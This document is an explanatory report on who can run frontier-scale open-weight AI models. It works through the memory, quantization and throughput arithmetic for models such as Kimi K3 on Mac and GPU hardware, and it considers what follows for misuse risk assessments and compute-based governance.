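# Who can run a frontier-scale AI model, and how misuse risk assessments should account for it

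## What is being asked, and why hardware mattered to misuse assessments

A frontier-scale AI model is comparable in size and ability to the most capable models that the public can use in the same year. It consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can in principle run the model. For some years, people tended to assume that only a few companies with datacenters full of specialised chips could do anything with these models, because they were so large. A misuse risk assessment estimates who might cause harm with a model and what obstacles they face, and hardware seemed to be one of those obstacles.

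### What a model is and what it takes to use one

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the output for a given input. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer then freezes the weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means passing a prompt through the frozen weights to get one token, adding that token to the text, and repeating the process until the answer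 is complete.

Training and running a model both use accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic and usually GPUs, but in very different quantities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, but suggests that running a single copy of a trained model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

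The largest chip fleets belong to hyperscalers, the term Sastry and colleagues use for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud divisions dominate the rental of computing power outside China. These fleets spend more time serving models than training them. Amazon's cloud division, for example, put inference at 90% of its workload. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it at once. Running a single copy takes more than a millionth of those chips, though, because a machine must hold the complete weights in memory however few people it is serving.

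A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can inspect every prompt. Anthropic screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the download includes no such screening. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. This distinction matters mainly to scientists who want to reproduce a model rather than just use it.

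### Four questions in one

"Who can use a frontier model?" runs together several questions that have different answers.

1. Who can train a frontier model? This takes a fleet, along with data and specialist staff.
2. Who can run one copy of one? This takes the weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them, fast enough that the answers are worth waiting for.
3. Who can run many copies at once? Here the number of chips counts, whether the copies serve paying customers or work together on one large job.
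4. Who can get the weights? For an open-weight model, anyone with an internet connection and the disk space. For a closed one, the developer, any partner that hosts it, and anybody who manages to steal them.

Different harms require different resources. Someone who wants help planning a single attack needs the weights and one running copy of the model. A fraud operation that writes to a million people a day may need many copies. A state that wants a better model than any available has to train one. Modifying a downloaded model, for instance to remove its refusals, takes resources much closer to those needed for running a model than for training one. NTIA noted that customization typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than building a model from scratch.

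Hardware became part of misuse assessments because of the second question. If running even one copy requires hardware rented from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler can see who is renting and cut them off. In security terms, the hyperscaler is a control point, a place where some party can see, refuse or stop a use. If one copy can run on a machine that a private person can own, that control point is gone, no matter how much hardware the hyperscalers have.

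### The argument from computing power

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. They argued that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, which gives computing power four useful properties.

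AI hardware is detectable because large clusters use so much power. The paper's example is an Amazon supercomputer of 20,000 Nvidia chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The hardware is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and read their specifications. It also comes from very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing datacenter GPUs. A government could therefore start with the chips if it wanted to find out who was building powerful AI or to stop someone from building it.

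All of this concerns hardware at industrial scale. The 25 megawatts is the power drawn by 2,500 servers with eight chips each. One server draws 10.2 kilowatts, too little to show up on a satellite image.

Comparing rules on development with rules on deployment, the paper notes that individual copies run "using a relatively small amount of compute", so finding the computers involved would be extremely difficult. It gives this as a reason to regulate training, because if nobody can police every copy, governments have to act before the copies exist. One of its proposed guardrails is to exclude small-scale computing from the scheme, and it says that dangerous uses on that scale would probably need other remedies. The paper has aged fairly well as a claim about training and mass deployment, but it did not try to show that an individual could not run a single copy.

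In one footnote, however, the authors did not expect edge devices, such as smartphones with inference chips, to be suited to "executing the most powerful AI models", because such models need many chips joined by fast links, as well as good network connections to reach users. That reason is largely about serving many people, and someone running a model for himself has no users to serve. Much of the later confusion seems to start with this failure to distinguish running a model from serving it to others. The main text makes the more careful claim that frontier models "cannot be efficiently operated at large-scale" on household quantities of consumer hardware. This is true, but it leaves open whether someone could run a single copy.

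The rules of the period also based their thresholds on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵. Such thresholds identify developers but have no bearing on who runs a model once its weights are public.

### Where assessments relied on it

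Few publications say outright that only a large operator can run a frontier model. The idea usually appears as a step in an argument about something else.

NTIA, for example, considered in its report whether takedown requests could limit the spread of weights. The agency reasoned that large or heavily used models are "more likely to leverage commercial datacenter infrastructure" than small or rarely used ones. Takedown requests can be sent to a commercial datacenter. But on the same page, the agency said that users can run open models on a local machine, where developers cannot monitor them, so it was describing a tendency rather than a barrier.

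An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's AI risk review should cover open-weight models. It says that users of a banned model would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run the model on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and "Those services can be reached by a US ban." But such a ban would not reach a copy that someone has already downloaded and runs on their own hardware. The article concedes that facilities outside US jurisdiction are a serious problem for enforcement. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, goes further and proposes GPUs that would not load a model unless it met a safety condition. The proposal depends on GPUs remaining a bottleneck for anyone who wants to run a frontier model.

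People who worry about theft have mostly assumed that a thief could run a stolen model without a hyperscaler's resources. In a report on securing model weights, RAND, the American policy research institute, warned that compromised weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, quotes the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues as saying that in some cases a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". If running the weights took a hyperscaler, stealing them would hardly be worth the trouble for anyone but a state or a very large company, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists attackers from amateur hackers to nation-states. It also records that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented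 theft of model weights. Almost everything known about frontier-scale models outside their developers' control therefore comes from models that the developers chose to release.

Some assessments skip the hardware question because they leave out open-weight models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, criticises Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for running to nearly 20,000 words without mentioning them. The essay's defences include filters on a model's output and limits on who may use it, which work only while bad actors lack the weights. The missing barrier here is restricted access rather than computing power, but the effect on a threat model is the same. It assumes that a company stands between the user and the model when there may be none.

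In a position that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". He said open weights may carry more risk because they are hard to guard or monitor and cannot be withdrawn. He did not cite the cost of running them as a safeguard. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, arguing that without them China could not build models more powerful than America's. This applies the hardware argument to training, where it is strongest.

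A newer version of the argument concerns the cost of running a model. Ord considers the possibility that ability will come increasingly from inference, with models doing far more computation on each task. By his rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training. With 10,000 times more inference (four orders of magnitude), a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ (0.7 × 4 = 2.8). The user pays for the extra computation, so having open or stolen weights would be worth less.

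Ord makes clear that this argument is conditional. Developers may instead spend the extra inference during training, to write better training data or to teach a new model to reproduce answers that the old one needed a lot of inference to reach. The developer has then paid for that inference, and anyone who downloads the resulting model gets much of the benefit at an ordinary running cost. The cost is also highest for a thief who wants to run a model on the scale of a commercial service, while someone with a single task might be able to afford a lot of inference.

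### The releases that changed the question

Open-weight models predate the present argument. Lambert starts his timeline with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the month of the NTIA report. The series of large releases that forced assessors to reconsider began in December 2024.

| Weights released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) |
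| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) |

R1 was the first of these to alarm people outside the field. An analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's index of its findings, described it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Kimi K3 made open weights a political fight. Its debut, with performance close to that of the best American models, prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario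 Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its weights were released on 27 July, the same day as Amodei's statement. In late September, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps, a common practice that makes it easy to misdate a threat. It opened the model to paying users on 23 October, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier before. For about two weeks, though, the model was in practice closed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December, and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called it the best American open-weight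 model in a while.

Several of these models carry licences with conditions. K3's, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold. Such terms may influence businesses, although courts have tested few of them, but someone planning a crime has little reason to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model. Once a model is released, its developer cannot take it back, because people who have downloaded the files can keep sharing them by other means. Assessors should therefore treat every model in the table, including the older ones, as still available.

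To run a copy of a model, a person who has downloaded its weights still needs a machine that can hold them. Park's *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3's successor in the "3T-class".

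## How much memory a very large model needs

Whether a machine can hold a model is mostly a matter of multiplication:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8) + KV cache + overhead

The parameters are the model's weights, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The KV cache is working memory for the text the model is processing, and the overhead is the memory the software itself uses. For a single user, the first term is by far the largest, and anyone can calculate it before buying a machine.

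### Kimi K3, worked through

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so nearly all of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), counts 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters as active, meaning that they take part in producing any one token. Some press coverage before the weights were released estimated the active count at 50 billion, about half the real number. That mistake affects estimates of speed but not of memory. The router picks a new set of 16 experts out of 896 for every token in each of these layers, and a few pages of text will use a large share of them, so the machine needs access to all 2.8 trillion parameters.

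Moonshot AI published most of these weights in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in four bits and adds an 8-bit scale for each group of weights. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI hardware, each group has 32 weights, so the scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. The weights should therefore need 2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 TB.

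Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of the release that the actual download is 1.56 TB. The difference comes mainly from weights stored in more than four bits. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions for running the model, the routed experts are in MXFP4. A user on Moonshot AI's download page describes the release as a mixture of MXFP4 and BF16, which takes 16 bits per weight. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, puts the average at about 4.49 bits. If 2% of the weights were in BF16 and the rest in MXFP4, the average would rise from 4.25 bits to about 4.49. With the more precise count of 2.78 trillion parameters given in mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, 4.49 bits per weight comes to 1.56 TB.

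The 70 GB difference between the estimate and the real file size determines whether K3 fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which has 8 × 192 = 1,536 GB of fast memory. K3 would fit with 46 GB to spare if the estimate were right, but the actual download is about 25 GB too big. One user on Moonshot AI's page recommended this server, and another pointed out that it falls just short. An assessor should use the download size rather than the estimate for any model that has already been published.

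Eight B300s, the next model up, have 2,304 GB in total (288 GB each), which leaves about 740 GB free. Four Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB each have 2,048 GB in total, which leaves nearly 490 GB, although the operating systems use some of that.

### Working memory and the KV cache

When a language model produces a token, its attention layers relate that token to all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, a layer needs a key, which is a list of numbers used to decide how relevant that token is, and a value, which is a list of numbers that the token contributes if it is relevant. Neither changes once the model has computed it. The software therefore keeps them all in memory instead of computing them again for each new token, and this store is the KV cache. In an ordinary design its size is

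2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for key and value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer.

The memory needed to store a model's context can exceed the memory needed for its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, 96 heads and a maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens. If every layer used ordinary attention, storing a key and a value of 128 numbers each per head at two bytes per number, each token would take up 4.6 MB. A full context would then need 4.8 TB, three times as much as the weights.

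K3's design avoids most of this. In 69 of the 93 layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size however long the text gets. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, puts one layer's summary at about the size of the cache that one of the other 24 layers needs for a few thousand tokens. The cache in those 24 layers still grows with the text, but they store the keys and values in compressed form, using a method called multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA shrinks the cache about tenfold, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, part of the documentation of Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer. Together, the two changes reduce the hypothetical 4.8 TB for a full context to roughly 120 GB. A context of 128,000 tokens, about the length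 of a novel, would need 15 GB. These figures are rough, and the real ones may well be lower. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16 would halve them.

Overhead is harder to calculate because it depends on the software. Programs like vLLM need room for intermediate results and for the buffers through which GPUs exchange data, and they leave a margin to avoid crashing. vLLM's configuration guide *Kimi-K3* (2026) lets the software use 95% of each GPU's memory. It also gives a minimum of 1,680 GB for the model, a pre-release estimate that is about 120 GB more than the weights actually take up. For one user with a moderately long context, adding 10% to the size of the weights seems reasonable.

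All users of a machine share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. At 15 GB per cache, a thousand simultaneous conversations would need 15 TB, nearly ten times the size of K3. Someone running the model only for himself needs one cache, or 15 GB.

### Quantization

Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per weight, and at that precision K3 would take up 5.6 TB. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. The software divides the weights into small groups and chooses a scale for each group to suit its largest weight. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest value the format can express, and stores that value as a short code, along with the group's scale. To use a weight, the machine looks up the value for its code and multiplies it by the scale.

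In MXFP4, the four-bit codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The table works through four made-up weights from one group, with a scale of 1/64. For comparison, the last column shows them rounded to two bits, which allow only four values, here −0.09, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.09.

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored weight | Restored from 2 bits |
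|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| −0.047 | −3.01 | −3 | −0.047 | −0.030 |
| 0.021 | 1.34 | 1.5 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.013 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

Storing the weights in four bits each changes them slightly but keeps them in the same order. Storing them in two bits makes the last two equal, and one of those more than doubles. Four bits often work well because a model has so many weights that small errors partly cancel out, but with two bits there is much more error to cancel.

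Anyone can quantize a finished model. A developer can also prepare a model for it through quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while training adjusts a more precise copy of them. This tends to produce weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot did this with K3 only from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage that follows the initial training on huge amounts of text. The four-bit version is the finished product, and Moonshot's published benchmark scores are for that version.

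K3 has no better 16-bit version, so an estimate based on 5.6 TB makes the model look almost four times harder to run than it is. But users can't download K3 and shrink it to a quarter of its size, as they could with a 16-bit model, because Moonshot has already done the shrinking. Making K3 any smaller means going below the precision it was trained for.

Moonshot reduced the hardware needed to run a trillion-parameter Kimi model from two eight-GPU servers to one without cutting the number of parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on the earlier model, gives it 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 8 bits per weight, that is 1 TB. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 H200 or H20 GPUs as the smallest workable cluster for a context of 128,000 tokens. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, enough to hold the weights but with little room for anything else. For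 K2.6, a later version, Moonshot trained a four-bit release that needs about 640 GB, according to Discoverer, which leaves plenty of room on eight H200s.

Several people have compressed K3 to below four bits per weight. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* keeps all the experts but stores their weights at an average of 2.5 bits. It mixes two, three and four bits, and spaces the available values differently for each group of weights. At that average, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 875 GB, which fits on one server with eight H200s. avlp12's *Kimi-K3-Alis-MLX-Dynamic-2.71bpw*, a version for Macs, averages 2.71 bits, or about 950 GB, which would only just fit into two 512 GB machines.

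The ability these versions lose is much less clear than the memory they save. QuantTrio made its conversion without any sample text, so the process did not account for which errors would hurt the model's answers. Moonshot's benchmark scores are for the four-bit model and do not apply to these versions. It would be rash to assume that a 2.5-bit K3 is either as capable as the original or harmless.

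### Removing experts

The other way to shrink a mixture-of-experts model is to delete some of its experts. One method, REAP, scores the experts by how much they contribute on a set of sample texts and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Since the experts make up nearly all of K3, the file shrinks almost in proportion to the number of experts deleted.

Pipe Network used this method to get K3 onto a single desktop computer. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, the converter processes the model layer by layer, so it never holds all of K3 in memory, and it leaves the remaining experts in their original MXFP4 encoding. The smallest of the three versions keeps 179 of the 896 experts, takes up about 350 GB, and loads on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

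It fits, but it may not be usable. The best evidence on the effects of such deep cuts comes from a slightly milder one, runrunway's *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts*, which keeps 224 experts, 45 more than Pipe Network's. It had no further training to repair the damage. In the model card, runrunway warns that "This is not Kimi K3 and it does not perform like Kimi K3," lists specific known failures, starting with severely degraded output in languages other than English, and tells readers to assume that none of K3's benchmark results hold. Pipe Network deleted even more experts, so there is little reason to expect better from its smallest version. Mlx-community combined both methods, keeping 160 experts at two bits per weight, and got K3 down to 181 GB for a Mac with 192 GB of memory.

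The choice of which experts to keep depends on the sample texts, and KOCPC says that Pipe Network kept those most relevant to a target workload. A version pruned using computer code might keep more of its programming ability than of its other abilities, so poor Chinese or French would not prove that it was useless for writing malware. An assessor should test that particular version on the harmful task rather than assume that it matches the original's scores or that general damage makes it harmless.

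### Other models and other machines

GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion and takes up 418 GB in a four-bit version for Macs, according to Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026). That is 4.5 bits per weight. At the same precision, GLM-5.3 needs about 420 GB, so it fits on a single 512 GB Mac Studio with some 90 GB left over. K2 is slightly too large for this machine because its trillion parameters need 531 GB at 4.25 bits per weight. mlx-community's *Kimi-K2.5-mlx-DQ3_K_M-q8* uses a mixture of precisions chosen to make the model small enough to fit. Others use more than one Mac, as Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes for K2.

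Kimi K3.1 Pro is no bigger than K3, despite the "3T-class" label. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, Moonshot kept the 2.8 trillion parameters and put its effort into further training of the existing model. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the release of the weights, 问舟 (2026) gives about 104 billion active parameters and at least 1.4 TB at four bits. He adds that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones to make long contexts less demanding to run. If the company stored the weights in the same way as K3's, they take up about 1.56 TB, and anyone who already has a machine for K3 can run K3.1 Pro without buying more hardware.

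Amazon's Ergo is a good check on the formula because Amazon released it in three precisions. TrustList's *Ergo* (2026) lists 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and downloads of 2.22 TB in BF16, 1.17 TB in the 8-bit format MXFP8 and 626 GB in MXFP4. The formula predicts 2.20 TB, 1.13 TB and 584 GB. As with K3, the estimate is furthest off for the smallest version, probably because Amazon also left some weights at higher precision. When it announced Ergo, Amazon (2026) mentioned customers who want to run models on their own hardware, but memory may not be the only obstacle at first. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) called it "a little unclear" how easy it would be for them to run Ergo, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips.

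The table compares these models with five machines. "Yes" means that the weights fit and leave room for at least one user's context.

| Model and version | Weights (GB) | One 512 GB Mac | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | Eight B200s (1,536 GB) | Four 512 GB Macs (2,048 GB) | Eight B300s (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 80% of experts removed | about 350 | Yes, but damaged | Yes, but damaged | Yes, but damaged | Yes, but damaged | Yes, but damaged |
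| GLM-5.3, 4-bit | about 420 (estimate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ergo, 4-bit | 626 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | about 640 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3, 2.5-bit | about 875 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | about 1,000 | No | Too tight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 1,560 (estimate) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

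### Why the published minimums for K3 disagree

Published estimates of the hardware needed to run K3 range from four desktop computers to 64 datacenter accelerators. The highest figure comes from the developer, Moonshot AI. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators" because inference becomes more efficient when more chips share fast connections. This is advice for a company with many customers. Fitting the model in memory takes far fewer chips, since 64 B300s have 18.4 TB, enough for almost twelve copies of K3. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) dismisses the recommendation as a footnote rather than a plan for sizing a cluster. GMI Cloud, however, presents it as a requirement, writing that "Self-hosting requires 64 or more accelerators." Using that sentence in a threat model would overstate the hardware barrier eightfold.

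For Nvidia's hardware, vLLM's developers list a minimum of one server with eight B300s, or eight GB300s, which pair the same kind of GPU with Nvidia's own processors. They write that K3 "can barely fit" on such a server. About 740 GB remain free, but they have a service in mind, where free memory limits how many conversations can run at once, and they add that most production deployments use several servers. NVIDIA (2026) also tested K3 on eight GB300s, and Runpod ran it on eight B300s with a context of 128,000 tokens. With B200s, the minimum vLLM's developers list is 16. Nine or ten would have enough memory, but these GPUs normally come in servers of eight.

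Older GPUs also work if there are enough of them. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports a successful deployment on two servers' worth of H200s, with 2,256 GB of memory. On Moonshot's download page, one user gave the minimum as 35 H100s. At 80 GB each, these would provide 2,800 GB, which is what K3 would need at eight bits per weight, so the user appears to have assumed the wrong precision. Another user corrected this and suggested that 21 or 22 would be enough, which is about right for the weights and a modest context.

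The same user thought the best option for an individual was a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. With 128 GB each, they have 2,048 GB of memory in total, the same as four large Mac Studios. A third proposal was to put four gaming GPUs into a computer with 2 TB of ordinary memory, so that the GPUs could hold the active parameters, which take up only 55 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter. K3 would fit in this machine, but it would run slowly because the active parameters change with every token, and the computer would have to keep fetching weights from the slower memory or do part of the work there.

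Reports of hobbyists running K3 also need checking against the formula. MindStudio, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, described a cluster of four 512 GB Mac Studios running K3, which built a working web app. Four such machines can hold the full model. But in another MindStudio article about a K3 cluster of this kind, the four Macs were using about 208, 200, 177 and 215 GB of memory, or 800 GB in total. That is only about half the size of K3's published weights, and some of it must have been cache and overhead. The Macs were probably running a version compressed to little more than two bits per weight, so that demonstration is weak evidence of what the original K3 can do on such hardware.

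## How fast the model runs on a given machine

A machine can have enough memory for a model and still run it too slowly to be useful. The minimum useful speed depends on the user. Openzeka (2026), an Nvidia reseller in Turkey that tested K3 on a single server, treats 15 tokens per second as roughly the fastest that people can read. Cloud services typically aim for more than 20 tokens per second, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Someone who leaves the machine working overnight can accept a much lower speed.

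The machine first processes the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). Different parts of the hardware limit the speed of each phase, so a machine can be fast at one and slow at the other.

### The limit on writing speed

To write one token, the machine has to fetch every active parameter from memory and do a little arithmetic with each. For a single user, the arithmetic takes much less time than the fetching, so

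tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the machine can read from its memory in a second.

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which take up 55 GB at 4.25 bits each. The machine has to read them from memory for every token it generates. The M3 Ultra chip in Apple's largest Mac Studio reads 819 GB per second, according to Willison, so one Mac could generate at most 819 ÷ 55 = 15 tokens per second. Four Macs reading in parallel could generate at most 59. A B300 reads about 8 TB per second, so a server with eight of them could generate at most about 1,160.

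The 55 GB is too low for the file that people actually download, though. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of models, explains that Moonshot used four bits only for the routed experts and 16 bits for everything else. By the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, one expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33 million weights. Each token passes through 16 of them in each of 92 layers, which makes 49 billion weights. The other 55 billion active parameters take up 16 bits each:

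(49 billion × 4.25 + 55 billion × 16) ÷ 8 = 26 GB + 110 GB = 136 GB

*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (LMSYS, 2026) provides a check on this. It comes from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and puts K3's attention weights alone at about 72 GB, which is more than 55 GB.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit at 55 GB per token | Limit for K3 as released (136 GB) | Limit for a dense model of K3's size (1,560 GB) |
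|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | 819 | 15 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Four Mac Studios | 3,276 | 59 | 24 | 2 |
| Eight B300s | 64,000 | 1,160 | 470 | 41 |

The row for one Mac is only for comparison, since K3 does not fit on it. A user who also compresses the 16-bit weights can get closer to the speeds in the 55 GB column, but the model loses some quality.

The machine also has to read the KV cache for every token it generates, but for K3 this adds little. LMSYS puts the cache at about 27 KB per token of context, so 128,000 tokens take up 3.5 GB, below the rough estimate of 15 GB in the previous section.

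### Why mixture-of-experts models made this possible

The last column of the table is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Four Macs could hold a dense model of K3's size but could generate at most two tokens per second with it.

In Mixtral 8x7B, an early mixture-of-experts model, 13 billion of the 47 billion parameters are active, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook. The share is much smaller in K3, at under 4%. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a dense model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the machine has to read 215 GB per token, so the model's maximum speed is lower than K3's on the same machine, even though it is a seventh of the size.

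Wang and colleagues report that, in the models they surveyed, total size keeps rising while the number of active parameters falls, and that a bandwidth of about 1 TB per second is now enough to run a recent large model at 20 tokens per second. Developers adopted this design to reduce their own training and running costs. It also suits a private owner with plenty of slow memory, though this seems to be a side effect.

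### Why real machines fall short of the limit

vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second for one user of K3 on eight GB300s, less than a quarter of the 470 that the bandwidth would allow. At that speed each token takes 9 milliseconds. Reading 136 GB accounts for only about 2 of them.

According to LMSYS, most of the remaining time goes to starting programs on the GPUs and combining results between them. A GPU runs many small programs, called kernels, one after another, and each of K3's 93 layers needs several. Starting a kernel takes time even when it has little to do. The GPUs also have to combine their partial results in every layer, and none can continue until all have finished. SGLang's developers raised the speed from 44 to 112.5 tokens per second by improving only the software. The largest gain, about 28 tokens per second, came from speeding up the exchanges between GPUs. An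 assessor who measures a model's speed in the week of its release should therefore expect it to rise on the same hardware as the software improves.

Adding GPUs helps a single user very little. When vLLM's developers went from eight GB300s to 16, they doubled the bandwidth, but speed rose only 6%, from 111 to 118 tokens per second, because the extra GPUs don't shorten the waiting. A company with 100,000 GPUs therefore can't run one conversation much faster than the owner of a single server can, though it can run many more conversations at once.

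Poorly tuned software can waste even more. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* reports that a heavily compressed K3 ran at 36 tokens per second on four B200s. That is a third of vLLM's speed on twice as many GPUs, even though the compressed model had far fewer bytes to read.

The best-known desktop result came from four Mac Studios. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, got 14.7 tokens per second with an 817 GB compressed version that kept all the model's experts. The limit for the four Macs was about 107 tokens per second if the makers of that version compressed everything equally, and about 27 if they left the attention layers at 16 bits. The result is close to the table's figure of 15 for one Mac only by coincidence, because the number of machines and the number of bytes were both different.

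### Reading the prompt

In prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens at once, so the machine can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic then takes longer than fetching the weights. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 208 billion operations per token for K3. The M3 Ultra can do 26 trillion operations per second, so one Mac could process at most 125 prompt tokens per second and four could process at most 500. Ziskind's four Macs processed 238 per second.

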